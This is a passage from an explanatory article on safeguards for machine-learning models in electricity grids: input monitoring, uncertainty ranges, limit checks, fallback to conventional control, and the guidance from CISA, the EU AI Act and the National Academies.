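Engineers can also monitor the inputs, for example to warn operators when a day is colder than any in the training data. The National Academies call the ability to detect such cases competence modelling, and list it among the qualities machine learning still needs to develop. Checking each input separately would miss unusual combinations, such as a freezing day in May, and false readings that an attacker kept within the normal range.

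A model's output can also include a measure of its uncertainty. One method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. If 99% of past errors were smaller than 2.5 GW, a forecast of 60 GW becomes 57.5 to 62.5 GW. On the cold day, this range would still miss the true demand of 67 GW, because the past errors all come from milder weather.

### Limit checks and fallback

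A limit check is a simple program or device between a model and the equipment it controls. It might let the model set a power station's output anywhere from 200 to 500 MW and change it by at most 10 MW a minute. If the model sends a command for 700 MW, the check caps the output at 500 MW, whether the command results from drift, a programming mistake, a false sensor reading or a backdoor.

The check can't stop a harmful command that looks normal. On the cold day, a forecast of 60 GW looks normal because operators have seen that figure before. Every power station could stay within its own limits while together they fell 4 GW short. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can easily keep power stations' settings within limits, but nobody sets line flows directly, because they depend on the rest of the grid. Capping one station could therefore overload a line elsewhere.

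A check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the model does. If a model makes a dangerous error in 3% of cases and the check misses one such error in 1,000, 3 dangerous errors get through per 100,000 cases. This calculation is wrong if the model and the check both rely on the same falsified thermometer readings. The National Academies suggest backing up cameras with radar or lidar, which can work well when image recognition fails.

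In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The National Academies recount the official finding that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed braking. A separate rule to brake for any object in the car's path would not have depended on that classification, although it might have made the car stop for plastic bags. The car also had a backup driver, who didn't react in time.

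The last safeguard is fallback, which means handing control to people or to conventional software. A utility could keep an older demand model running beside the new one and switch to it when the new one seems to be failing. Fallback can limit the damage from almost any failure, but only if somebody notices it. That was the trouble at FirstEnergy in 2003, where operators didn't know their alarms had stopped working.

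Conventional software can take over as a fallback at once, whereas people need time to work out what is happening and may be out of practice. An attacker who knows what triggers the fallback might set it off, so utilities need to know that it works under difficult conditions.

### What authorities ask for

The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published in December 2025. Its main table lists "lack of explainability" as one of ten risks. The agencies write that difficulty understanding how a model reaches decisions makes it difficult to diagnose and correct errors and to audit the system. They list longer recovery times, safety risks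 and harder troubleshooting among the effects.

This is essentially the argument from delay, endorsed by the agencies. But the table doesn't cite any measurements of recovery times, so it shows what the agencies believe, not how large the effect is. It lists drift, poor data, false alarms and overreliance separately, and a readable model could suffer from all of them.

The agencies advise utilities to explore interpretable models or explanation tools "where possible", but call it an open question whether these techniques are adequate for operational technology. They are much firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The reason they give is that these models may be unreliable and can make up plausible but false information, not that they are opaque.

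Most of the practical advice concerns safeguards that work without opening the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that utilities:

- ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI
- test a system away from live equipment first
- log its inputs and outputs, and set limits on safe behaviour
- restrict active control by AI unless a person is involved
- send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network
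- set thresholds for switching back to conventional or manual control, and plan how to bypass the AI if it fails

They also want operators to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They tell utilities to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose where a product contains AI, how it uses the utility's data, and any sign that it can give improper advice. Utilities should also be able to switch AI features off. The guidance, which also covers explanation and testing, is voluntary.

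Human control may be the weakest of these safeguards. The agencies themselves warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. The National Academies cite research showing that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and people supervise more robots. A rule that a person must approve each command could therefore look reassuring but add little protection.

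The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, keep technical records, test the systems, and make them resistant to adversarial inputs and poisoned data. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. A load forecast used only for scheduling may not count as a safety component, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout.

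The act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly. This doesn't ban black boxes, since a utility might use a forecast properly if it comes with clear instructions and known error rates. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made about them with the help of high-risk AI, but this right doesn't cover infrastructure systems. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

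The National Academies cannot impose rules, and their report reflects what experts knew at the end of 2024. It calls for research into explanations that let engineers trace an error to the training data or to unfamiliar conditions. In discussing robots, however, it notes that behaviour people can understand isn't necessarily safe. It gives more attention to testing whole systems, detecting unfamiliar inputs and designing equipment that can tolerate a model's mistakes.

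The committee also goes further than CISA and its partners on public disclosure. It wants developers to disclose their models, training data and test methods, and an independent body to analyse incidents, including near misses. Grid operators might object that publishing details of a model could help attackers. Reports of near misses carry less of that risk if they leave out those details. They could record how long engineers took to find and fix each fault, and whether the engineers could read the model.
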